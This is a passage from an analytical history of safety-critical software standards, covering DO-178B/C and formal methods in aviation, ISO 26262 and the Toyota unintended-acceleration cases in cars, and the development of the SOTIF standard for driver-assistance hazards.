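Formal methods could still save money by preventing mistakes before testing began. Lockheed wrote the mission computer software for its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical analysis. Amey, whose company owned SPARK and so had an interest in its success, reports that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected, mostly because engineers found far fewer bugs in the expensive Level A tests and had much less retesting to do.

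Companies also had a reason to avoid offering unusually strong evidence. Thomas attended a meeting at Britain's air traffic control service about a system that would use SPARK and formal proofs. Someone objected that if the service gave its regulator such good evidence once, the regulator might always demand it. The service went ahead anyway. But a company with this worry will tend to do no more than the standard requires, which makes it hard for a better method to spread unless a standard requires it.

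Attempts to make formal methods compulsory in civil standards failed. In April 1989 an MP asked whether 00-55 would conflict with a coming international standard for industrial systems, and the minister replied that officials were trying to maximise what the two had in common (Hansard, 1989). The international work led to IEC 61508, which recommends formal methods for the most critical software. Jones and Thomas say major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to require them.

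### DO-178C and the formal methods supplement

By 2004 developers had many questions about DO-178B, and software engineering had changed. That December, RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to revise the standard. According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), the revision was to proceed "without raising the bar", because DO-178B was thought to strike an appropriate balance between effort and confidence already. This judgment was based on experience, and the committee had no public measurements to check it against.

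The committee had to consider the economic impact of each change and keep the new edition compatible with the old. Its first instructions were to minimise changes to the text. After long discussions, it gave itself more room to deal with new techniques, but it put most of the new material in separate supplements, including one on formal methods. This is a sensible way to write a standard for a changing technology, because future committees can add a supplement on a new technique without reopening the core document, and developers who do not use the technique can ignore it.

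The committee had also planned to write down the reason for each objective early on, partly to help settle its own debates. Pothon says the text came too late for that, though a companion document now includes it. Some of these reasons must be thin, since Holloway and Graydon could not find a rationale for every objective.

*Testing or Formal Verification*, an article about the new guidance, dates DO-178C to the end of 2011, while Rushby dates it to January 2012. One probably uses the date on the document and the other the date of its release.

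*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) describes the supplement's aim as making formal methods "at least as good as" the conventional approach. Before letting developers replace tests with proofs, the drafters therefore had to work out what the conventional approach achieved. Modified condition/decision coverage was an obvious difficulty because it measures how thoroughly tests exercise code, which does not apply to a proof.

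Brown and colleagues, who worked on the supplement, describe four objectives that together replace it. The developer must:

- cover each requirement completely, and verify any assumptions behind the proof;
- show that the set of requirements is complete, so that every input has a specified output and every output has specified inputs;
- check that information does not flow through the code in ways nobody intended;
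- find any code that can never run or that the developer has switched off.

In the thrust reverser example, a proof would quickly expose the leftover maintenance switch, because the switch would allow the reversers to deploy with no weight on the wheels. But a proof covers only written requirements. If the switch also affected the brakes, a proof about the reversers would not reveal that effect. The check on the flow of information is meant to catch such problems.

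Brown and colleagues wrote in 2010 that, under the supplement, testing would remain mandatory and the primary way to verify the final program. Proof could replace testing for some properties, such as the longest time a program might take to run. A developer who proved a property of the source code would also have to show that it still held after translation into the code that the aircraft's computer runs.

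Airbus and Dassault replaced some tests with formal verification and found it cost-effective, according to *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA. They saved the most in maintenance, because after a change engineers could rerun the proofs instead of rewriting and repeating tests.

DO-178B's caution therefore left developers for 19 years without a settled way to get credit for proofs. It is harder to say whether the delay made aircraft less safe. The known software failures in flight came mostly from wrong requirements, and a proof that code meets its requirements would not have prevented them. But engineers on SHOLIS found flaws in the specification itself by trying to prove properties of it, so wider use of formal methods might have caught some of the bad requirements.

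### Whether DO-178B works

By 2014 more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had blamed software failure for destroying one with passengers aboard. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found this record comforting but surprising. Twenty-two years after DO-178B was published, there was still no public experimental data on whether it worked. Nobody had published the rate of defects in Level A software, a comparison of all the levels, or a test of any single objective.

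Daniels found one relevant study, a 2003 report by Andy German on an analysis of the C-130J's software. The analysis used tools to look for suspicious features in the code without running it, and found no significant difference between Level A and Level B. This counts less against the standard than it might seem to, because the two levels share nearly all their objectives and the extra one at Level A concerns tests. But it doesn't support the idea that Level A software fails a hundred times less often than Level B software.

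Daniels and Tudor, writing when about 27,000 jets were in service, say that no passenger jet has been destroyed because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. This claim doesn't cover accidents in which the software met its requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a sensor failed and the flight control software, correctly implementing its requirements, pushed the nose down.

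The thrust reverser requirement in the worked example is also a simplified version of a real one. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, partly because its reversers and spoilers deployed late. Under the requirements, they could not deploy until both main landing gear struts registered weight. Another A320 overran a runway at São Paulo in 2007, when the pilot pulled only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. The other reverser was known to be out of order, but under the requirements neither reverser could deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.

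Airbus designed the A320 before DO-178B existed, so these accidents are not evidence that DO-178B failed, but they do show what it doesn't cover. Under DO-178B, developers take the system's requirements as given and check whether the software implements them. Tests with full coverage would have confirmed that the A320's software waited for both struts, as required. Rushby concludes that essentially all software failures in flight come from bad requirements and none from programming errors, which means that DO-178B does what it sets out to do but doesn't address the main danger.

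Even the good result may owe a lot to factors other than DO-178B. Rushby mentions the industry's thorough accident investigations, its long experience, and the close resemblance of new airliners to old ones. Aircraft makers also supervise their suppliers closely. Some of these advantages may be fading, because companies have outsourced software work to firms without the same safety culture. If DO-178B depends on these advantages, it could stop working even if its text stays the same.

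Pilots have probably helped the safety record too. When a unit that measures airspeed and motion failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that airlines have relied less on automation than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails. Because the record depends partly on pilots' rescues, it is weaker evidence of how software would perform without them.

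Heimdahl and colleagues looked for something better than DO-178B by reviewing standards from other safety-critical industries and polling practitioners, most of whom thought their company's software standard was effective. They found nothing better, and concluded that DO-178B was expensive but had served the industry well, and that no evidence justified a radical change. The poll is weak evidence, because people who have spent years following a standard cannot easily know what would have happened without it. Practitioners mainly recommended getting the requirements right, which agrees with the accident record.

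Daniels proposed an experiment that would provide better evidence. One team would verify some existing open-source software to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage would show what each level adds. The experiment would not measure how DO-178B affects the way people write software, but it would be cheap compared with certifying an aircraft. Eight years later, Daniels and Tudor still based their case for DO-178B on its service record.

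The lack of evidence matters most when companies try to save money. Some argue that certain DO-178B objectives are unnecessary, and they may be right. But as Daniels warns, an industry that does not know why the standard works could stop doing something that has been preventing accidents.

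## Car electronics before and after ISO 26262, 1994 to 2026

Unlike aircraft makers, carmakers had no standard of their own for safety-related electronics until 2011, although by then computers controlled the engine and helped with the brakes and steering in most new cars. In the United States, the government did not approve their designs in advance. Each company decided for itself what made a good safety argument and usually kept its arguments private.

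### How carmakers argued for electronic control

In older cars, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. An electronic throttle replaces the cable with sensors, a computer and a motor. Carmakers claimed that the car would detect a failure in this system and respond in a way the driver could handle. They did not usually claim that the system would never fail, since nobody could verify that.

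The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter of a 2012 report, describes the usual design of electronic throttle control. Two sensors measure the position of the pedal, and the computer records a fault if they disagree. A second processor monitors the first, and springs pull the throttle nearly shut if the motor stops driving it. Depending on the fault, the car may let the driver continue at reduced power, or it may stop the engine. Stopping the engine is not always safe, because it can strand the driver in a dangerous place.

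For brakes and steering, carmakers relied more on the mechanical parts they had kept. A faulty anti-lock system could switch itself off and leave the driver with ordinary hydraulic brakes. If the motor in an electric power steering system stopped, the driver could still turn the wheels with more effort. It was harder to argue that the motor would never steer by itself. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyses a steering computer whose sensors can either shut down or drift. Drift is more troubling because the computer may keep using the wrong readings and steer the car against the driver's wishes.

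Years before ISO 26262 existed, German companies agreed on a common way to monitor engine computers, known as E-Gas, through a working group of their industry association. The first of its three levels controls the engine. The second calculates how much power is permissible given the driver's demand and compares this with the engine's actual output. In the third, a separate chip checks the processor by sending it test problems with known answers, and can cut the power if the results are wrong. Texas Instruments (2023), a chip maker, calls E-Gas a "well-trusted safety-architecture" and suggests using it for other systems.

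The method was better at catching hardware faults than software errors. Mauser and Thurner's *Electric Throttle Control* describes a safety analysis in which the control software "was considered as correct" and engineers looked only for hardware faults that could disrupt it. The second level of E-Gas can catch some programming mistakes because it calculates the permissible power separately. But it won't help if the engineers misunderstood what the car should do and built the same error into both levels.

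### The argument from long use

Carmakers reuse parts and programs from one model to the next, so they can also argue that a design is safe because it has already run for years without trouble. ISO 26262, the car-specific standard, later put numbers on this argument, which it calls "proven in use". For the most critical systems, the rate of dangerous incidents has to be below one in a thousand million hours, with 70% confidence. By the zero-failure rule, this takes

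$$t \ge \frac{-\ln(0.3)}{10^{-9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^9 \text{ hours}$$

of use without an incident. Butler and Finelli thought such totals out of reach for expensive fault-tolerant computers, but a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, reach this one in three years.

As is usual with testing, the design and its use must stay much the same, and somebody must notice the failures. A broken part will probably turn up at a dealer's workshop, but a program that fails once and then recovers may leave no evidence of the failure.

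### Who could check

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards require, for example, that brakes stop a car within certain limits, but leave the design to the manufacturer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve safety analyses or software before a car goes on sale, but investigates afterwards if drivers complain. To establish a safety defect, it must prove that a substantial number of failures have occurred or are likely, and that they pose an unreasonable risk. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, NHTSA does not consider it part of its mission to search a design for possible weaknesses.

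European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. The National Academies say that manufacturers must show, usually to independent auditors, that they have carried out safety analyses such as fault trees. BSI's *Safety as Standard*, a 2020 interview with the functional safety engineer Edith Holland, describes type approval as a narrower check of particular features such as lights and brakes, with the manufacturer responsible for overall safety. Both accounts could be right, since an auditor can confirm that an analysis exists without redoing it.

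Outsiders could learn little about how the car industry validated its software. The National Academies committee visited four large carmakers and a supplier, and still could not confirm which techniques they used across the industry. Carmakers had a similar problem with their own suppliers, who wrote most of the software and wanted to keep their designs confidential.

### The MISRA guidelines and IEC 61508

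The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British group of carmakers, suppliers and academics, made the first serious attempt at common rules. In November 1994 it published *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*. Engineers were to rate how well a driver could control the car after a failure, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable", and each rating corresponded to an integrity level from 0 to 4. Higher levels called for more thorough design and testing. From level 2, the guidelines recommended using only a restricted subset of a programming language, and in 1998 MISRA published rules defining such a subset of C.

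The guidelines were voluntary, and a company could ignore them without telling anyone. But they gave engineers a way to decide which software needed the most care, and they reflected how heavily a car's safety depends on its driver.

The general standard IEC 61508 appeared between 1998 and 2000. Its users identify hazards, estimate the risk and assign a safety integrity level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. But its drafters had mainly industrial plants in mind, where engineers can add a separate safety system to a machine and check the whole installation on site. Cars may use one computer for both control and protection, are mass-produced, and contain systems from many suppliers. German companies began outlining a version for cars around 2004, and the work moved to ISO.

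### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011, but some engineers had already applied it in draft. In a Swedish thesis, Gradin and Ortman applied the final draft of January 2011 to a collision-avoidance system for the truck maker Scania, although the first edition covered only passenger cars. The second edition, in 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance for chip makers.

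A developer starts by listing how a system could malfunction and the situations in which this would be dangerous. For each combination, the developer rates the severity of the harm, how often drivers are in that situation (exposure), and how many could avoid the harm (controllability).

| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
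| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Under 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | | Over 10% | |

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. ISO 26262 gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

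Suppose a car is creeping towards people on a crossing when its throttle opens wide without anyone pressing the accelerator. Someone could die, so the severity is 3. Drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in slow traffic, so a cautious engineer might rate exposure at 4. The brakes can overpower the engine, but a startled driver only a few metres away may not brake in time, so the engineer rates controllability at 3. The total is 10, so the throttle control must meet ASIL D.

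A colleague could object that people are directly in front of the car for much less than a tenth of driving time, which lowers exposure to 3, and that nine drivers in ten would brake soon enough, which lowers controllability to 2. The total is then 8, or ASIL B. Neither engineer has made an obvious mistake, but the colleague's rating would save the company a lot of money. SAE International, an engineers' association, later published guidance to make such ratings more consistent.

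### Hardware targets and software methods

ISO 26262 limits how often random hardware failures may cause a hazard. It also sets targets for the share of failures that the design can handle.

| ASIL | Hazardous hardware failures per hour | Single failures made safe | Remaining failures not left hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | below $10^{-8}$ | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| C | below $10^{-7}$ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
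| B (recommended) | below $10^{-7}$ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| A | no target | no target | no target |

If the safety-related parts of an ASIL D unit have a combined failure rate of one per million hours, at most 1% of those failures may cause the hazard on their own. That 1% is $10^{-8}$ per hour, which is the whole hourly allowance. The last column concerns failures that do no harm until something else breaks. For example, if one of two pedal sensors fails and nobody notices, the driver is relying on the other alone.

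The target for ASIL D is ten times looser than aviation's figure for a catastrophic failure, and there are far more cars than airliners. If a failure occurred at exactly $10^{-8}$ per hour in ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, it would happen about 30 times a year. Some of these failures would hurt no one, because drivers often recover. Developers may also derive their own target from the record of a similar, well-trusted design.

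As in aviation, software has no numerical target. ISO 26262 recommends methods more or less strongly according to the ASIL, and gives modified condition/decision coverage its strongest recommendation only at ASIL D. BSI's interview describes the result as an implied "accepted" level of risk, with no quantitative safety target for the whole car. The standard also does not cover hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and ISO later wrote separate guidance for those.

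### What the safety case contains

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, which in the first edition is an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the system meets them. The evidence comes from "work products", the documents that a developer produces during the project, such as the hazard analysis, safety requirements and test reports. Someone independent of the project has to review the most important documents, but at every safety level this person may work for the same company.

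The first edition also advised developers to compile the work products progressively into the safety case. Critics complain that a company can read this as permission to submit an index of documents as the safety case. Industry guidance does little to discourage this. The German electrical industry association ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* lists the safety case as another item to review after the safety plan, analyses and concept.

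An index can show that engineers drew a fault tree in which two pedal sensors fail independently, but engineers writing an argument would have to explain why the sensors are independent, and someone might then ask what could connect them. ISO 26262's guidance warns that a company can supply many pages of evidence without explaining how they relate to safety. The problem is therefore less the standard's requirements than how easily a busy company can satisfy an assessor without fully meeting them.

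### What NASA found in Toyota's throttle

Toyota put electronic throttles in the Camry from the 2002 model year, long before ISO 26262. As complaints of sudden acceleration increased, NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

NHTSA had heard complaints of unintended acceleration for decades. In the 1980s, the Audi 5000 attracted 556 for every 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28. According to the National Academies, investigators could not think of any way for the throttle and brakes to fail together and leave no trace, so they concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. That inference was sound for a stuck cable, which would still be stuck afterwards, but it is weaker for software, which may work perfectly after a restart. Toyota's electronic throttle was separate from the brakes, however, so a report that both had failed at once was still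 a reason to suspect the driver.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry. The team had access to the designs and more than 280,000 lines of code, and tested six cars whose owners had complained. It also studied 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration in all makes of car, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Complaints did not jump when Toyota introduced electronic throttles but did rise with publicity, which counts somewhat in Toyota's favour.

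The team found a weakness in the pedal, which had two sensors to protect the driver from a single fault. In one car, a "tin whisker", a thin crystal that had grown from a metal surface, had affected both sensors by connecting their signals. In certain conditions the computer would not detect this, and a specific second fault could then open the throttle wide. NASA thought this was an unlikely explanation for the complaints, because such faults should usually have left trouble codes, and the expected pattern did not appear in warranty records.

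The software was harder to judge. Every task running on the computer could access about 9,000 variables, so any task might interfere with another's data. NASA estimated that checking all the variables by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks, and Toyota said it had done this. The computer could also restart while the car was moving, too quickly for the driver to notice, and the car kept no record of it.

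NASA's tools found no software defect that could by itself cause unintended acceleration. The team concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described, but added that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". It had not evaluated the standards and processes Toyota used to manage hazards. It estimated that people reported unintended acceleration about once a year for every 100,000 vehicles, so nobody could expect to reproduce it in six cars.

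This careful conclusion became stronger as people repeated it. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, the leader of the NASA team said there was "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. Toyota's chief quality officer for North America went much further, saying, according to WardsAuto, that the company had designed and tested the system to ensure that "a real world, un-commanded acceleration of the vehicle cannot occur". NASA had not shown that such an acceleration was impossible, and no amount of testing could have shown it.

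Outsiders had trouble checking any of these statements. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for lawyers suing carmakers, complained that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. The consultancy had an interest in the dispute, but its complaint had merit, since the published software appendix left out whole pages.

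### The Oklahoma trial

Other experts got a closer look through a court case. In 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed after leaving a highway in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The case went to trial in October 2013.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had studied the source code for many months. He said that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one important task from running. That task both set the throttle and ran many of the safety checks, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open without the checks that should have closed it. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in tests, the backup did not always act while the driver's foot stayed on the brake.

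Barr also challenged two of Toyota's claims about the computer's memory. NASA had assumed that the main memory could detect and correct its own errors, but Barr testified that it could not. Toyota had calculated that the program used at most 41% of the space reserved for temporary data, but Barr put the figure at 94%, not counting some functions that could call themselves repeatedly. If the program ran out of that space, it could overwrite data that kept the tasks running.

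Barr had shown a way for the throttle to stick open, but not that this had happened in Bookout's car. The fault he described would leave no trace, and he could say only that it had more likely than not caused the crash. Toyota maintained that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

The MISRA publications were voluntary, so both sides could use them. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer who later led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, testified that Toyota had fallen short of accepted practice, using the 1994 guidelines to show what a careful carmaker would have done. Toyota had already told NASA that its own coding rules were older than MISRA's 1998 rules for C, and that it followed about half of MISRA's rules. Barr disputed this too, saying that the two sets had only 11 rules in common and that Toyota's code broke five of those.

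The experts also counted violations of MISRA's coding rules. NASA had checked 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations, while Barr checked all of them and found more than 80,000. These totals are poor evidence of danger. Almost 99% of NASA's violations came from three rules about macros, a kind of programming shorthand, and a program can break such rules thousands of times without harming anyone. Barr's claim that one task both controlled the throttle and ran the checks on it was much more serious, and counting coding violations would not have uncovered that problem.

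The jury found for the plaintiffs, awarded $3 million and decided that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared the company over another Camry crash. A civil verdict needs only a balance of probabilities, so engineers can still reasonably doubt that software caused the Oklahoma crash. But in 2014 Toyota admitted misleading American customers with other safety claims, about floor mats and sticking pedals, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion.

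If ISO 26262 had existed when Toyota designed the Camry, and Toyota had followed it, its engineers would have had to rate the hazard, show that a fault in one part of the software could not disable the checks on that part, and write down their safety argument before any crashes occurred. But no American official would have had to read that argument. NHTSA has since compared six safety standards, including ISO 26262 and DO-178C, in a study of car electronics, but it has not made ISO 26262 compulsory.

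NASA had also pointed to a simpler protection, in which pressing the brake always closes the throttle. This lets the driver cut the engine's power whether the unintended acceleration comes from a tin whisker, a programming mistake or a floor mat, even if the engineers didn't predict the fault.

### The third edition

As of December 2026, the third edition of ISO 26262 is still a draft. On 14 October, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, so voting continues into January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed updating. The committee has also renamed the part on hazard analysis from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to *ISO/WD 26262-3*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

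The draft of Part 8 still accepts long use as evidence of safety. It still covers only malfunctions, not how well a system performs when working normally. It also exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears, unless their makers alter them, so carmakers will be able to keep selling cars designed under the older editions for years.

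## Hazards without a fault and the interim SOTIF specification, 2019 to 2022

Suppose a car's emergency braking system relies on a camera, and its software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a stopped vehicle. The car brakes hard, and the driver behind runs into it. The camera, the computer and the brakes have all worked as designed. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, so an engineer following it may find nothing to correct.

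ISO first dealt with such cases in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2019). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise although nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes these hazards to incomplete requirements and technical limitations. For example, a requirement is incomplete if nobody specified what the car should do at an uncommon road sign, and a radar with too short a range has a technical limitation. The same problem had already occurred in aviation at Warsaw, where the A320's reversers deployed late because they followed their requirements.

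### Why driver assistance needed its own document

A pedal sensor measures a position, so engineers can say exactly what a correct reading would be. But software must interpret the data from a camera or radar, and nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a car. ISO gives examples of what can go wrong. A rising sun can dazzle a camera, rain and snow can affect radar, and a heavy woollen coat can affect ultrasonic sensors. Drawings of a running child, which some places put on roads to slow drivers down, can also fool a camera. Carmakers were fitting such sensors to ordinary cars to keep them in lane, hold a safe distance and brake in emergencies, so misinterpretation became a routine design problem.

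Machine learning adds to the difficulty because a program may learn a coincidence in its training data instead of the feature that matters. If most of the stopped vehicles in the training pictures were dark, it might treat any dark shape as a vehicle. Drivers may also contribute, for example by trusting a lane-keeping system enough to let go of the wheel. SOTIF covers such misuse if the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

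*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of work on the document to 2016. The developers of ISO 26262 could have added the material to their own standard. Kurt Shuler of the chip technology company Arteris, quoted in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019), said that the group decided on a separate standard in a "close vote" and that sceptics questioned the need for one. The sceptics had a reasonable case, since an inadequate requirement is arguably just another design fault. In the full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO accepted that this view is possible but maintained that these hazards need different measures. That seems right for the bridge shadow, because checking the program against its specification would not reveal the problem.

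### A provisional form with a lower bar

ISO issued the 2019 document on 10 January as a Publicly Available Specification, or PAS. The rules of the time, ISO/IEC (2017), described a PAS as "not fulfilling the requirements for a standard". A simple majority of the committee members voting could approve one, whereas a full standard needed two-thirds of them in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. With 20 members voting and no abstentions, a PAS would need 11 votes in favour and a full standard would need 15. A PAS lasted three years and could be extended once, for up to three more. Committees could publish competing specifications on the same subject.

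ISO did not explain in the document why it chose this form, but there are some likely reasons. Carmakers were already selling the systems, and engineers had little agreed practice to follow. The vote for a separate standard had been close, so a simple majority may have been easier to get than two-thirds. *Development of the ISO 21448* (Schnellbach and Griessnig, 2019) reported that the working group planned a full standard within the next three years, which matches the first term of a PAS. The work overran slightly, and ISO withdrew the specification on 30 June 2022, nearly six months after that term ended.

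### What the specification covered

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the car watches the road. ISO intended the specification for emergency systems and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, but "additional measures might be necessary", and ISO did not say which. This fairly reflected what was known in 2019, but it gave the least guidance to developers of driverless cars, who arguably had the greatest need for it.

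The specification left out airbags, stability control and other systems that engineers already had trusted ways to check. This reduced the risk of standardizing methods too early, because companies did not have to replace proven methods with untried ones. Some of its measures could still apply to new features of these systems, such as using a camera to help an airbag anticipate a crash.

The specification was goal-based. A company that claimed compliance had to list the objectives stated at the start of eight clauses and argue that it had achieved them. Everything else, including all the tables of methods, was guidance.

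### The four scenario areas

The method sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous for a particular system and whether its developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The bridge shadow starts in Area 3 because no one has thought of it. If a test driver comes across it, it moves to Area 2. If engineers then change the system so that it no longer brakes for shadows, or stop it from operating where such shadows occur, the scenario moves to Area 1. Developers repeat this until they can argue that both hazardous areas, 2 and 3, are small enough. The method does not address Area 4.

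Developers begin by describing the function and its known limits. In one of ISO's examples, the system works between 5 and 80 km/h and can brake at up to 0.9 g, which is close to the hardest stop an ordinary car can make. Next, they consider what could happen if it braked for no reason. The driver behind might not stop in time, so the hazard needs further work. They set a target for how rarely it may happen, rather than assigning it an ASIL, the safety level used in ISO 26262.

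They then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the dangerous behaviour. They can start from a weakness of the sensor and ask where it would matter, or from a list of road, weather and traffic conditions and ask how each would affect the sensor. Either approach might identify the bridge shadow. ISO suggests collecting data while overtaking lines of trucks whose long shadows cover the passing lane.

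Once they know about the shadow, engineers might improve the software or make the system wait for a radar to confirm the obstacle. They might also limit how hard or how long it brakes, to make a false alarm less dangerous. Each remedy has a drawback. A system that waits for the radar may miss a pedestrian whom the camera detected correctly, and one that brakes gently for shadows will also brake gently for real obstacles. Developers therefore have to test the changed system for missed obstacles as well as false alarms.

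The remaining steps are to test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and decide whether to release the system. The search can include long drives, fleet tests, simulation and random inputs. If the tests reveal dangerous behaviour, the company can still accept the system conditionally, provided it shows by a set date that the risk is reasonable.

ISO's own version of the braking example uses a radar, which can mistake a manhole cover or a drinks can for an obstacle. The engineers limit the braking and eliminate every known trigger except a moving can. They accept that one because they assume cars very rarely meet moving cans. The assumption is plausible, and a developer could collect data to support it, but the example includes none.

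### How far to drive

ISO also shows how to derive a target for false braking from accident statistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's drivers have one rear-end collision every 5 million km. Simulations of following distances and reaction times suggest that one false braking in ten would cause a collision. If false braking is to cause collisions no more often than drivers already do, the system may brake falsely at most once every

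$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10} = 500{,}000 \text{ km}.$$

Under the zero-failure rule, a company needs about 1.5 million km without a false braking to show with 95% confidence that the average rate is no more than one per 500,000 km. Fifty test cars could cover that distance by driving 30,000 km each. Stopping at 500,000 km would give only 63% confidence, which is acceptable in the example if the rest of the calculation is cautious enough.

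The target is less strict than it looks. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct a similar calculation from the 2022 standard and point out that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. The 2022 example partly compensates for this by assuming that every false braking causes a collision, whereas the 2019 calculation assumes that only one in ten does. If a system just met the 2019 target and prevented half of ordinary rear-end collisions, the total would rise by 50%, because for every two collisions before, there would be one that the system failed to prevent and two that it caused. A company could avoid the increase by making the target at least twice as strict. The specification provides for a safety factor but does not set its size.

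A good average across a fleet can also hide a dangerous location. ISO considers it unacceptable for a car to brake every time it meets a particular structure, such as a bridge, even if the fleet rarely encounters that structure. This is a sensible addition, because the same driver may pass under the bridge every day.

### What changed in June 2022

The full standard is more than three times as long, but its binding part is still short.

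| | 2019 specification | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 54 pages | about 180 pages |
| Automation levels | 1 and 2, with a caveat about higher ones | 1 to 5 |
| Aim for unknown hazardous scenarios | Reduce them as far as acceptable effort allows | Reduce their probability until it meets an acceptance criterion |
| Suggested methods for judging the remaining risk | 12 | 16 |
| After the cars go on sale | No separate clause | A clause on monitoring |
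| Clauses with binding objectives | 8 | 9 |

The most important change is probably that the decision to stop searching for unknown scenarios now depends on the risk that remains. Under the 2019 wording, a company could stop when more effort seemed unreasonable. The standard also separates the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that counts as reasonable, from the validation target, which is the test result that shows the system meets that criterion. The specification did not distinguish the two.

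ISO added a list of work products to each clause and brought remote operators into the scope. It also dropped the caveat about higher levels of automation, but set no firm rules for testing them. Putze and colleagues found that the word "shall", which marks a requirement, still appeared only in the objectives, which were abstract. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes statistics-based testing as compulsory for unknown scenarios, but Putze and colleagues found that none of the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires a company to quantify risk. A company with no figures could therefore probably still claim compliance, though an assessor might be hard to persuade.

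Putze and colleagues also criticised how the standard screens hazards. Engineers decide only whether a hazard could cause harm and whether people could generally control it, not how often the situation occurs. ISO 26262 uses graded ratings for all three, and the SOTIF standard does not explain why it uses less detail. Even after three years of provisional use, the SOTIF standard also does not define "hazardous behaviour", a term it uses to define several others, including SOTIF itself.

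Regulators gave the document legal weight even though its objectives are abstract. According to Putze and colleagues, United Nations rules on automated lane keeping require assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. A German regulation on autonomous vehicles treats compliance with the standard as enough to show that a safety assessment is up to date. A manufacturer can therefore gain a legal advantage by complying with a standard that leaves most of the method to the manufacturer's judgment.

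### Whether the unknown area is small enough

Developers cannot count the scenarios in Area 3, although the four-area diagram suggests that the area is measurable, because no one has thought of those scenarios yet. A count would not be enough to measure the risk, which also depends on how often cars meet each scenario and how much harm follows. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous areas, and concluded that manufacturers cannot tell from the standard when the remaining risk is low enough to release an automated vehicle.

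Birkemeyer and colleagues also reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios by computer. To satisfy the standard, the scenarios would have to cover foreseeable misuse and all the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and help uncover hazards. They concluded that existing techniques did not produce such scenarios. The most common techniques start from recordings of real traffic and concentrate on other road users, so they could easily miss a trigger such as a shadow. If such tests stop revealing new triggers, there may be few left to find, or the tests may be repeating similar conditions.

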